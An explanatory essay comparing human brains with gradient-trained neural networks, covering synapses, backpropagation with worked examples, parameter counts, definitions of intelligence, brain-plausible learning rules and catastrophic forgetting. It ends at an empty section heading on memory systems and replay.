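# Biological brains and gradient-trained neural networks: how they differ and whether their intelligence can be compared

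## What is being compared: brains, trained networks and meanings of intelligence

The human brain and the artificial neural network both consist of many small elements with adjustable connections. In a brain, the elements are living cells, and the connections change as a person grows and practises. In an artificial network, the elements are steps in a calculation, and the connections are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such networks now write working computer code, pass professional examinations and solve open problems in mathematics, before discussing what they still lack. Researchers disagree about how far similar results indicate that brains and networks are similar in kind, partly because they use the same words ("neuron", "learning" and above all "intelligence")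 for different things.

The shared vocabulary goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the nervous system. They treated each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices can do simple calculations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), they accidentally laid the foundation for artificial intelligence.

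### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branching fibres, the dendrites, collect signals from other neurons. If the combined effect pushes the cell's voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts roughly a thousandth of a second and travels down an output fibre, the axon. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so it conveys information by when and how often it fires.

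A synapse is the place where the axon meets another cell. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell either more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses also store much of what a brain retains. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a 2025 review, describes them as contact sites that both transmit and store signals.

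The storage depends on synaptic plasticity, lasting change in the strength of connections between neurons. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that when a neuron fires, the pulse can also travel backwards into its dendrites and let in calcium, which allows individual synapses to change. These changes happen over different timescales. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for only seconds, some need minutes of sustained activity, and others change only after hours, once the cell has built new proteins. Chemicals such as dopamine influence whether a synapse changes and by how much. Zador and colleagues point out that the brain also alters its own wiring, whereas the layout of an artificial network normally stays as its designers made it.

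### Artificial units, weights and gradient descent

The artificial counterpart of a neuron is a unit. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Training changes the weights, also called parameters, which usually start out random.

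Training needs a measure of error: a single number E that is large when the network's output is far from the desired output. For every weight one can then ask how E would change if that weight went up a little and all the others stayed put. The answer is the gradient for that weight. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

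or, in symbols, w′ = w − η · ∂E/∂w, where the learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, equal to 2, and should output 9 when its input is 3. It multiplies the input by the weight and outputs 6. If the error E is the square of the difference between the actual and desired outputs, E is 9. The gradient of E with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18, which raises the output to 6.54 and reduces the error to about 6.05. Training repeats this step many times over many examples, adjusting all the weights together, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to compute the gradients.

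### How a language model is made and used

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text. It reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of 4.6. Gradient descent reduces the total error. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens.

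After pretraining, a model can continue text but may not respond helpfully to requests. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and learns from rewards instead of example answers. It might receive a reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly, for instance. DeepSeek used both methods to train separate specialist models for different fields, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

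After that the weights normally stay fixed. A deployed model can still do in-context learning, which is improvement during use that comes from the model's input, with no change to its weights. If the input includes a few words in an invented code with their translations, the model may well translate the next word correctly, but it loses this ability in a new session without those examples. Zador and colleagues regard in-context learning as a workaround because the context window (the stretch of text the model can take in at once) is a buffer that empties between sessions, however long it grows. They also mention a possible biological analogue in brief synaptic changes that hold recent context.

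Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, observes that an artificial unit's output depends only on its present input, while a biological neuron's depends on what it received in the recent past. Stone also observes that a chatbot stops when the conversation does. The first point is true of a single unit, but the whole model takes in the conversation so far, including its own earlier words, each time it produces a token, so its behaviour within a session depends on the past.

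### Counting neurons, synapses and parameters

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, of which *The uniqueness of the human brain* places about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet. The total comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that so small a sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other total count he could find, which used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, gave a mean of 67 billion. He found no clear explanation for the gap.

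The total number of synapses in the brain is only an estimate, obtained by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. Stone uses 7,000 synapses per neuron and gets 6 × 10¹⁴. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves such products, on the grounds that each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving Stone's figure gives 3 × 10¹⁴. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* estimates that the human cortex has about 10¹⁴ spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. A range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the whole brain covers all of these estimates.

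Parameter counts are exact where developers publish them, but several leading companies do not publish theirs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the counts for two recent models with published weights, one larger than the other, and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the count for a third, which is larger still. All three are "mixture-of-experts" networks, which contain many alternative sub-networks and pass each token through only a few, so most of the weights are unused at any one step.

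| System | Quantity | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Neurons | about 86 billion (plausible range 61 to 99 billion) |
| Human brain | Synapses | roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Parameters | 284 billion (13 billion active per token) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Parameters | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active per token) |
| Kimi K3 | Parameters | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active per token) |

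By these counts, there are about 36 to 360 synapses for every parameter of Kimi K3. A synapse and a weight are not equivalent units, so this ratio does not measure how much larger models must become to match a brain. A weight is one number that multiplies one input, and its value is fixed once training ends. A synapse's effect varies with its position and with recent and current activity. A signal that arrives far out on a dendrite reaches the cell body weaker and later than one that arrives nearby. Recent activity changes the synapse's strength for seconds. Some receptors respond strongly only when the chemical signal coincides with enough electrical activity in the receiving cell, so near-simultaneous inputs have more effect than scattered ones.

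The receiving neuron also does more than add up its inputs. Patel and colleagues report that researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of a single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. When the researchers removed the effect of one class of receptor, a single layer was enough. A good deal of computation therefore happens inside the cell, and counting synapses leaves it out.

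A language model, however, applies the same weights to every token in its input, so one weight may be used at thousands of positions in a text, whereas a synapse works at one place in one circuit. There is no agreed way to convert between the two. The counts support the claim that a brain has about 36 to 3,500 times as many adjustable connections as these models. The lower figure compares the low synapse estimate with Kimi K3, and the higher figure compares the high estimate with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The counts support very few conclusions about what either a brain or a model can do with its connections.

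### Three meanings of intelligence

Psychologists have no agreed definition of intelligence. When two dozen prominent psychologists each gave a definition for a 1986 volume, no two were quite the same, according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Comparisons of brains with machines mostly use three meanings of the word.

One meaning of intelligence is performance on given tasks. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI in 1968 as making machines do what would require intelligence if people did it. Performance is easy to score, but Chollet argues that a fixed task invites shortcuts. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves. People use planning, memory and study to play chess, and in the 1970s many researchers thought the game called on the whole of human reasoning. Deep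 Blue's builders learned how to make a chess machine, but not much about human thought.

Another meaning is breadth over many tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled some seventy published definitions down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned the sentence into a formula:

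Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20. Deep Blue scores very low because it gets reward in one rather complex environment and almost none elsewhere. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation.

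Nobody can compute Υ exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition rather than a test. They were also unsure how people would score, because much of the human brain is set up for human senses. The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor, though it calls the attempt conscientious. Chollet objects to any absolute scale because he argues that human abilities are broad but specialised. People are very good at finding short routes between points on a map but bad at finding the longest route, and they fail at puzzles in four dimensions. He would therefore measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and for practical purposes would use the human range.

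Chollet proposes the third meaning, efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither they nor their designers knew in advance, the more intelligent system is the one that ends up more skilled. The comparison must account for both built-in knowledge and practice because developers can use either to raise a system's skill without improving its ability to learn new ones. Given unlimited data, a program that merely stores the right response to a dense enough sample of situations will play any video game well but have hardly any ability to deal with something new.

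The idea that intelligence is the ability to learn is older than AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites the psychologist H. Woodrow, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and notes that people more readily use the word "gifted" for children who learn fast than for people who know many facts. This ability is hard to test. Chollet applied his definition in ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure little more than aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one.

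The ranking of a pocket calculator, a chess engine and a six-year-old child depends on which of these meanings is used. On performance, it also depends on the task, since the calculator is best at multiplying long numbers and the engine is best at chess. On breadth, the child is far ahead because she talks, draws, climbs and guesses what her brother wants, while each machine does one thing. She also ranks first on efficiency, because an ordinary calculator and an engine like Deep Blue acquire no skills from experience. If a rule of chess changed, a child who plays badly would soon learn to play by the new rule, even if she still played badly. Legg and Hutter make the same point with stronger players: Kasparov would still be formidable after a rule change, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

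Breadth and efficiency are separate properties, though the child has both. A collection of the calculator, the engine and a hundred thousand other single-purpose programs might do more things than the child can, but it could not learn to do a new one.

Trained networks are a harder case than the box because they did get their skills from experience. In Chollet's formal scheme, the "intelligent system" is the training procedure together with the network it alters. The finished network in use is a "skill program", a frozen product of learning. A person has no such division, because the same brain learns chess and plays it, and it keeps learning during the game. The scheme was easy to apply in 2019 to networks that played a single game. It is harder to apply to in-context learning, in which a language model with frozen weights can pick up a task from a few examples, because it is debatable whether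 the model has acquired a skill or applied one it already had from pretraining. Any figure for the model's learning efficiency depends on the answer, because its experience is either those few examples or those examples plus trillions of tokens. Figures for human learning efficiency have the same ambiguity, since a person who meets a new puzzle already has childhood experience and an evolved prior, the structure and biases that the genome gives a brain before any individual learning.

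## How each system finds out which connections to change: theory and physiology

Most connections in both brains and artificial networks are several steps away from the result. A tennis player who hits the ball into the net gets one piece of feedback, but any of a vast number of synapses may have contributed to the stroke. Working out which connections should change, and in which direction, is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks, but how brains solve it is an open question. Etter (2025) surveys brain-inspired learning methods in *The brain as a blueprint* and acknowledges that nobody yet knows the precise rule by which synapses change.

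### Backpropagation in a network with two weights

Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and working back. The smallest network that shows the method has two weights in a row. An input x passes through the first weight, w₁, to a hidden unit h (hidden because it is neither input nor output), and from there through the second weight, w₂, to the output y. Both units simply pass on what they receive. Let the input be 1, the first weight 0.5, the second weight 2 and the target 2. The error E is half the squared difference between output and target, where the half cancels a 2 that would otherwise turn up in the gradients. The forward pass gives:

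h = w₁ × x = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

y = w₂ × h = 2 × 0.5 = 1

E = ½ × (y − 2)² = 0.5

The backward pass starts at the output. A small rise in y changes E at a rate of y − 2 = −1, so a higher output would reduce the error. Since y is w₂ times h, the gradient for the second weight is:

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − 2) × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

The first weight affects the output only by way of the second. A small rise in w₁ raises h by the same amount, because the input is 1, and raises y by twice that amount, because the second weight is 2. The gradient is therefore:

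∂E/∂w₁ = (y − 2) × w₂ × x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight becomes 0.7 and the second 2.05. The output rises to about 1.44 and the error falls to about 0.16.

A deeper network repeats the same multiplication. Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, gives the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

δₗ = φ′(uₗ) × (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁)

Here δₗ is the error signal for layer l, φ′(uₗ) is the slope of each unit's activation function at its current input, and Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the matrix of weights to the next layer, transposed to carry the error backward. One pass from output to input gives the gradient for every weight in the network.

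In the small example, the second weight's update requires only the activity of the hidden unit and the error at the output, both of which are close at hand. The first weight's update also requires the number 2, the strength of a different connection further along. A computer looks that number up in memory, but a synapse has no known way to read the strength of another synapse on another cell.

### Objections to backpropagation in the brain

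Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised this difficulty in a 1989 article about the excitement over neural networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) traces the later objections from that article. Chemical synapses carry signals only one way, so an error cannot travel back through the synapse that helped to cause it. The brain has plenty of feedback connections, but they are separate synapses. To run backpropagation, each would have to match the strength of its forward partner, even as that strength changed from 2 to 2.05, a difficulty now called "weight transport".

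Timing is another problem. In backpropagation, no layer can update until the forward pass has finished and the error has come back, so something has to switch the whole network between computing its output and correcting its weights. Ororbia objects that neurons have no external clock to do this. He adds that the error in an artificial network changes only the weights, whereas feedback in the cortex changes the activity of the neurons it reaches.

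Errors can also be positive or negative. In the example, −1 means the output was too low, and an output of 3 would have given +1, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Separate groups of neurons might carry positive and negative errors. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) mentions this possibility but leaves the problem out of its own model by letting error neurons take negative values.

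Finally, the gradient for the second weight uses h = 0.5, a value from the forward pass, so the network must store its activity until the error arrives. For speech or movement, engineers use backpropagation through time, which stores the activity from every moment of the sequence and works back through all of it. Al Mubasher and Awad see no sign that brains keep and replay such a complete, ordered record.

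A further objection is that a spike is all-or-none and so has no usable slope φ′. This matters less in engineering, because programmers substitute a smooth slope during the backward pass and keep the spikes in the forward pass. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a spiking network trained this way reaches 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in a thousand categories. A spiking network can therefore perform well, though this one still got its weights from backpropagation.

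These objections all apply to the idea that the brain literally carries out backpropagation. They don't rule out other processes that could produce similar weight changes, and researchers have proposed many.

### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment drops the requirement that return connections match forward ones. Each return connection gets a random strength at the start and keeps it. Suppose this strength is 0.7 in the example. The second weight's gradient is still −0.5, because calculating it doesn't use the return connection. The first weight's signal is now −1 × 0.7 × 1 = −0.7 instead of −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.57 and 2.05, the output rises to 1.17, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. The error still falls, but more slowly than with backpropagation.

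A random number of −0.7 would move the first weight the wrong way, to 0.43, and the output would drop to 0.88. The network still recovers if the calculation continues in very small steps. The first weight falls below zero, after which the second weight shrinks and eventually turns negative too. Along the way the error climbs to about 6, twelve times its starting value. The two weights settle at about −2.09 and −0.96, whose product is 2, so the output is correct. The second weight now has the same sign as the random return connection, which is the alignment in the method's name.

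Plain feedback alignment does badly in large networks. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a 2018 comparison in which it reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. Methods that partly restore the match between forward and return weights do far better. One method copies only the sign of each forward weight to the return weight, which Etter considers more plausible for a brain because it requires only that both connections excite or both inhibit. In another, Weight Mirror, the return weights learn to match the forward ones. A 50-layer network trained this way had an error rate of 23.4% on ImageNet, against 22.9% with backpropagation. Weight transport, the oldest of the objections, now looks like the easiest to answer, but these methods still send an error signal back through the network from the output.

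### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

Predictive coding lets the error change the activity of the network before it changes any weights. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error units register the difference between prediction and activity. In the two-weight network there are two such differences:

ε₁ = h − w₁ × x

ε₂ = y − w₂ × h

The network reduces a total called the energy, F = ½ε₁² + ½ε₂². During learning, the input stays at 1 and the output stays at its target, 2. At first the hidden unit's value, h, is 0.5, so ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 1. The output error then pushes h up, while the hidden unit's own error, which grows as h leaves its predicted value, pulls it back. The two balance when ε₁ = w₂ × ε₂, at h = 0.9, with ε₁ = 0.4 and ε₂ = 0.2.

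The weights change only at this point, each in proportion to the activity where its connection starts and the error where it ends. The first weight changes by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 times the learning rate, and the second by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 times the learning rate. Every quantity in each update is available at the synapse being changed.

However, the output error still reaches the hidden unit through a return connection of strength 2. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, accept that their networks need matching weights, but reply that the forward and return connections join the same two cells and change by the same amount, so connections that start equal stay equal. If they start unequal, a slow decay of old values can make them converge. Al Mubasher and Awad count predictive coding among the methods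 that relax weight transport, which is fair only if one accepts this kind of reply.

Predictive coding and backpropagation are also closely related. Song and colleagues point out that if the weights change during the first few steps of settling, the updates are equivalent to those of backpropagation. Once the activity has settled, the updates differ. In the example they are 0.4 and 0.18, whereas backpropagation gives 2 and 0.5. Earlier researchers mostly treated this difference as a defect and tried to suppress it. Song and colleagues argue that it is an advantage, and call the principle prospective configuration. The network first finds the activity it should have had, here 0.9, and then changes its weights so that this activity will occur next time.

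In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose the sight of the river drives one hidden unit, which drives both expectations, and all three weights are 1. The only error is in the expected sound. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound, but also the shared weight from the sight of the river, which weakens the correct expectation of salmon. For a small step, the expected smell falls by half as much as the expected sound.

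With prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at two thirds. The prediction of smell is then too low, so the smell output also has an error, and the weight for smell increases. This increase offsets most of the loss, and the expected smell falls by only a seventh as much as the expected sound.

Song and colleagues compared networks of both kinds, choosing the best learning rate for each. Prospective configuration learned faster in a 15-layer image classifier, and it had a clear advantage when the weights changed after every example. Backpropagation normally averages over a batch of examples before changing the weights, which an animal can hardly do. Prospective configuration also did better when examples were scarce, when the meaning of the outputs kept changing, and in three simple tasks with rewards. However, the largest image test was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in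 ten classes, and the settling makes each update require a lot of computation on ordinary computers.

### How far the substitutes scale

Several other methods differ more from backpropagation. Forward-Forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, and each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. E-prop, a method for spiking networks, keeps a running record at each synapse and so avoids working back through time. Dendritic Localized Learning uses a local rule modelled on dendrites. The results below are among the strongest that Al Mubasher and Awad found for each method in a literature search that ended in June 2026.

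| Method | What it relaxes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Matching return weights | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet |
| Weight Mirror | Copying of weights | 23.4% errors on ImageNet, against 22.9% |
| Predictive coding | Stored activity, and partly the separate phases | Close to backpropagation with about 15 layers on a reduced ImageNet |
| Forward-Forward | The backward pass | 26.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.2% |
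| E-prop | Working back through time | Speech sounds and two Atari games, somewhat below backpropagation |
| Dendritic Localized Learning | Several requirements at once | Competitive on small image sets, untested on full ImageNet |

The evidence is fairly clear that methods that still send an error signal back from the output come close to backpropagation on large tasks, while strictly local methods do not. Al Mubasher and Awad say they would change their minds if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or in a GPT-class language model, with comparable computing, but they found no such result.

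This is good evidence about what engineers should use now, but weaker evidence about brains. Al Mubasher and Awad stress that today's chips are built for the large, regular multiplications used in backpropagation and run scattered local updates inefficiently. In a brain, every synapse can change at once without waiting for a shared processor. Sorting photographs into a thousand labelled categories is also an odd test of how an animal learns.

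### What experiments have found in living neurons

The best-known rule measured in real synapses is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Henry Markram and colleagues demonstrated it in 1997, and Bi and Poo characterised it in cultured hippocampal neurons in 1998. The synapse grew stronger when the sending neuron fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weaker when the order was reversed. The effect faded roughly exponentially as the gap between the spikes widened.

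A synapse that is active just before its target fires may have helped to make it fire, so the rule strengthens it. The rule takes no account of whether the spike was useful, so by itself it would give the tennis player's brain no information that the ball hit the net. Such a rule can still pick out recurring patterns. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a spiking network with 6,400 excitatory neurons that used it to reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits.

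Dopamine may carry information of that kind. A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so an animal that expects 0.8 and gets 1 has an error of +0.2. On the standard account, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward does not arrive. Etter describes this as a global error signal and doubts that it is the main means of credit assignment, though it might switch learning on and set its direction together with more local signals. Because dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, synapses that helped and synapses that hindered receive the same signal.

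A broadcast message becomes more useful if each synapse keeps a temporary mark of its own recent activity, known as an eligibility trace. In a "three-factor" rule the weight change is:

Δw = η × M × e

where η is the learning rate, M is the broadcast signal and e is the trace, which records recent joint activity of the two cells. Synapses that were inactive have no trace and do not change. The trace also bridges the delay between an action and its result, which a window of 20 milliseconds cannot do.

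Experiments on mice have found plasticity on a suitable timescale in the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places and events. A single long-lasting electrical event in a cell's dendrites can strengthen inputs that were active seconds earlier or later, which is long enough to link a place to what happened there. But this does not solve the problem of the first weight in the example, because a trace records only that a synapse was active, not how its activity affected anything further downstream. Al Mubasher and Awad accordingly list the lack of deep credit assignment as the main drawback of three-factor rules.

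Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT looked for more specific signals in a study published in *Nature* in February 2026. Experimenters usually cannot tell what a given neuron ought to do, because nobody knows how it contributes to behaviour. The team solved this problem with a brain-computer interface. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they chose eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex and linked their activity to a visual display and a sugary reward. To earn the reward, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and others less active. The mice learned to do this within a week.

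The team used fluorescent indicators to watch both the cell bodies and the dendrites, where theorists had long expected teaching signals to arrive. During learning, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites. When the researchers suppressed these signals by interfering with the dendrites, the mice failed to learn.

This is the strongest physiological evidence so far that the cortex does more than broadcast. Like the second weight in the worked example, the interface determined whether more activity in a given neuron helped or hurt, and it was outside the brain, where no synapse had access to it. The mice still acquired signals with the right sign for each group. The intervention makes it unlikely that these signals were merely a by-product of learning. But opposite signs for the two groups fall far short of a gradient, which also has the right size. Backpropagation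 carries gradients across many layers, while the neurons in this task acted on the display directly. It is also unknown how the mouse's brain worked out the signals.

*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026) describes an even narrower task, in which a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex controlled the speed of a moving reward port. Across 78 sessions with 10 mice, performance improved within the first 40 trials, or about seven minutes. That seems fast if the brain must find one cell among millions using a general reward signal. But a mouse might succeed by strengthening a familiar pattern of activity that happens to include the chosen neuron, which would require much less precision.

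### Does the brain approximate gradients?

This evidence may mean that the cortex runs some approximation of backpropagation. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues argued for this in a 2020 review, and Max and colleagues have since worked out a circuit that might do it. They note that neurons in humans, monkeys, mice and birds respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli. If the cortex has error signals, they reason, it would be odd if it did not use them fully, and backpropagation is the most effective known way to use them.

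In the model by Max and colleagues, each cortical area has one group of neurons that represents things and another that carries errors. The connections between areas follow measurements from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Activity and learning run continuously, with no separate phases. In simulations with several areas, the model learned about as well as an ordinary network trained with backpropagation, while two rival models, which compute errors inside dendrites, did worse when errors had to cross more than two areas. The question of negative errors remains. The simulations also used noisy copies of the forward weights as return weights to make computing easier, although Max and colleagues cite a mechanism by which a brain might learn the return weights.

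Song and colleagues argue that the brain uses a different principle from backpropagation. They observe that networks trained by backpropagation need many more exposures to a stimulus than brains do, and tend to overwrite old learning with new. They also reanalyse earlier experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick to a target against a disturbance that went one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. Later, participants met the "blue" disturbance on a red background. This changed how they compensated the next time the background was blue, even though blue had been absent from the trial.

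A small network with prospective configuration reproduced the result. The disturbance activated the hidden unit for the blue context, and learning then changed that unit's connections. The same network trained with backpropagation did not change those connections and failed to reproduce the result. This is suggestive, but earlier researchers had explained the same data with Bayesian models, in which people infer the most likely context from the evidence. The behaviour supports the idea that people work out the context before they learn. It is weaker evidence about how neurons do this, and a network that had already learned to infer contexts could perhaps behave the same way under backpropagation.

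The two readings are closer than they look. For small changes, the change in error is approximately the sum, over all weights, of gradient times weight change:

ΔE ≈ Σ (∂E/∂w) × Δw

Any rule that reduces the error in small steps must therefore agree with the gradient on balance. The predictive coding update above does so, and so does feedback alignment with the random number 0.7. Almost every successful learner approximates gradients in this weak sense, so we learn little about brains from the claim that they do too. Researchers disagree about how close the approximation is and what produces it. Closeness may not matter much, since Max and colleagues found no correlation in their model between its performance and how closely its weight changes followed those of backpropagation.

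Experiments could distinguish between the two views. If Song and colleagues are right, feedback should first move neurons towards the activity they will show after learning, and lasting synaptic changes should follow. If the cortex computes something close to a true gradient, the signal at each neuron should be proportional to that neuron's effect on the outcome. An interface like the one at MIT, which fixes each neuron's effect in advance, seems a good way to test the second prediction.

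### Learning rules and ability

Artificial networks are not necessarily worse for using backpropagation, even if the brain does not. Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous, has suggested that it may be the better algorithm, at least for storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. Large language models can answer questions on more subjects than any one person, although even the largest model counted earlier has far fewer connections than a brain.

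The suggestion fits the different circumstances of the two learners. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses has roughly 40,000 to 400,000 synapses for every second of a long life. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 20 tokens of training text for every parameter. Because a brain has many connections and little experience, it would gain most from a rule that lets it learn a lot from each event, while a language model, which has far more text per connection, would gain most from a rule that compresses well.

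Still, nobody has run a controlled comparison. The models were trained on far more text than any person has read, which may explain much of their wider knowledge regardless of the learning rule. Many of a brain's synapses also serve sight, balance and movement, which a count of facts doesn't measure.

The learning rule also does not determine what a system can do once it has learned. In the two-weight network, backpropagation, feedback alignment and predictive coding all end with weights whose product is 2. The individual weights differ, and with an unlucky random number both are negative, but every version gives the same output for every input. In a large network, the rule can affect which solution training finds, how many examples it takes and how much old learning it disturbs, so the brain's rule is worth knowing. But proof that the cortex computes exact gradients, or nothing like them,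 would not change what a language model can do.

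## Learning throughout life and learning before use: experiments on forgetting

People keep learning while they use what they already know, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous and colleagues write that biological learning happens on many timescales, from seconds for getting used to a stimulus to years for lifelong learning, while a language model has only two, pretraining and use. One reason to separate training from use is that a network can lose old knowledge when it learns something new, a failure called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference.

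### Why a second task erases the first

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 1. Training raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0, because its input is 0. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 3. The network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent raises each weight by 1, to 2 and 1. The network now solves task B, but on task A it outputs 2 instead of 1.

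The network can solve both tasks with weights of 1 and 2. But any two weights that add up to 3 give zero error on B, so B's error does not favour the pair that also solves A. Both tasks use the first weight, and training on B changes it without taking the error on A into account.

The loss gradually disappears if the two tasks alternate. Suppose each example changes the weights just enough to correct its own error. After each turn of B, the error in A's output is half what it was after the previous turn (1, then 0.5, then 0.25), and the weights approach 1 and 2. Developers get much the same benefit in pretraining by mixing texts on many subjects, but they must still have the old material whenever they add something new.

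Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit or a single digit to 1. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with 2. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After another five rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, got worse at first. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of hidden units, different learning rates and several other changes, but none solved the problem.

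A score of zero can exaggerate the loss, because these early studies counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit was close to its correct value. Other researchers measured how long a network took to relearn the old material and found that it often recovered very quickly, so its weights must have kept some of what it had learned. French adds that later work also found deeper losses.

### How people forget

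McCloskey and Cohen also gave their network a task that Barnes and Underwood had given to people in 1959. The participants learned to answer each cue on a list with a particular word, then learned a new answer to each cue. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compared the results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. People lost the first answers gradually, and could still recall more than half of them once they had stopped improving on the new ones. The network lost nearly all the first answers before it got any of the new ones right.

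Human forgetting is also selective. In an experiment by Goodmon and Anderson (2011), people studied a set of words and practised recalling some of them. In the final test, they recalled 81% of the practised words, 68% of the unpractised words unrelated to them, and only 55% of the unpractised words related to them. Strengthening one memory can therefore weaken related ones, much as training on B disturbed A because both used the same weight. The two cases differ mainly in how much of the earlier learning survives.

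Brains sometimes suffer more drastic losses. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Although they had known the 40-second delay before, they relearned it no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had first learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. McClelland and colleagues cite unpublished work by Michael Merzenich in which highly repetitive hand and arm tasks made neurons in the relevant area of cortex respond too much alike, and coordination of the limb broke down. Practising a varied set of exercises could correct this in both monkeys and people. These cases suggest that brains are vulnerable to the same problem and usually avoid it by the way they store and rehearse what they learn.

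### Two memory systems and replay

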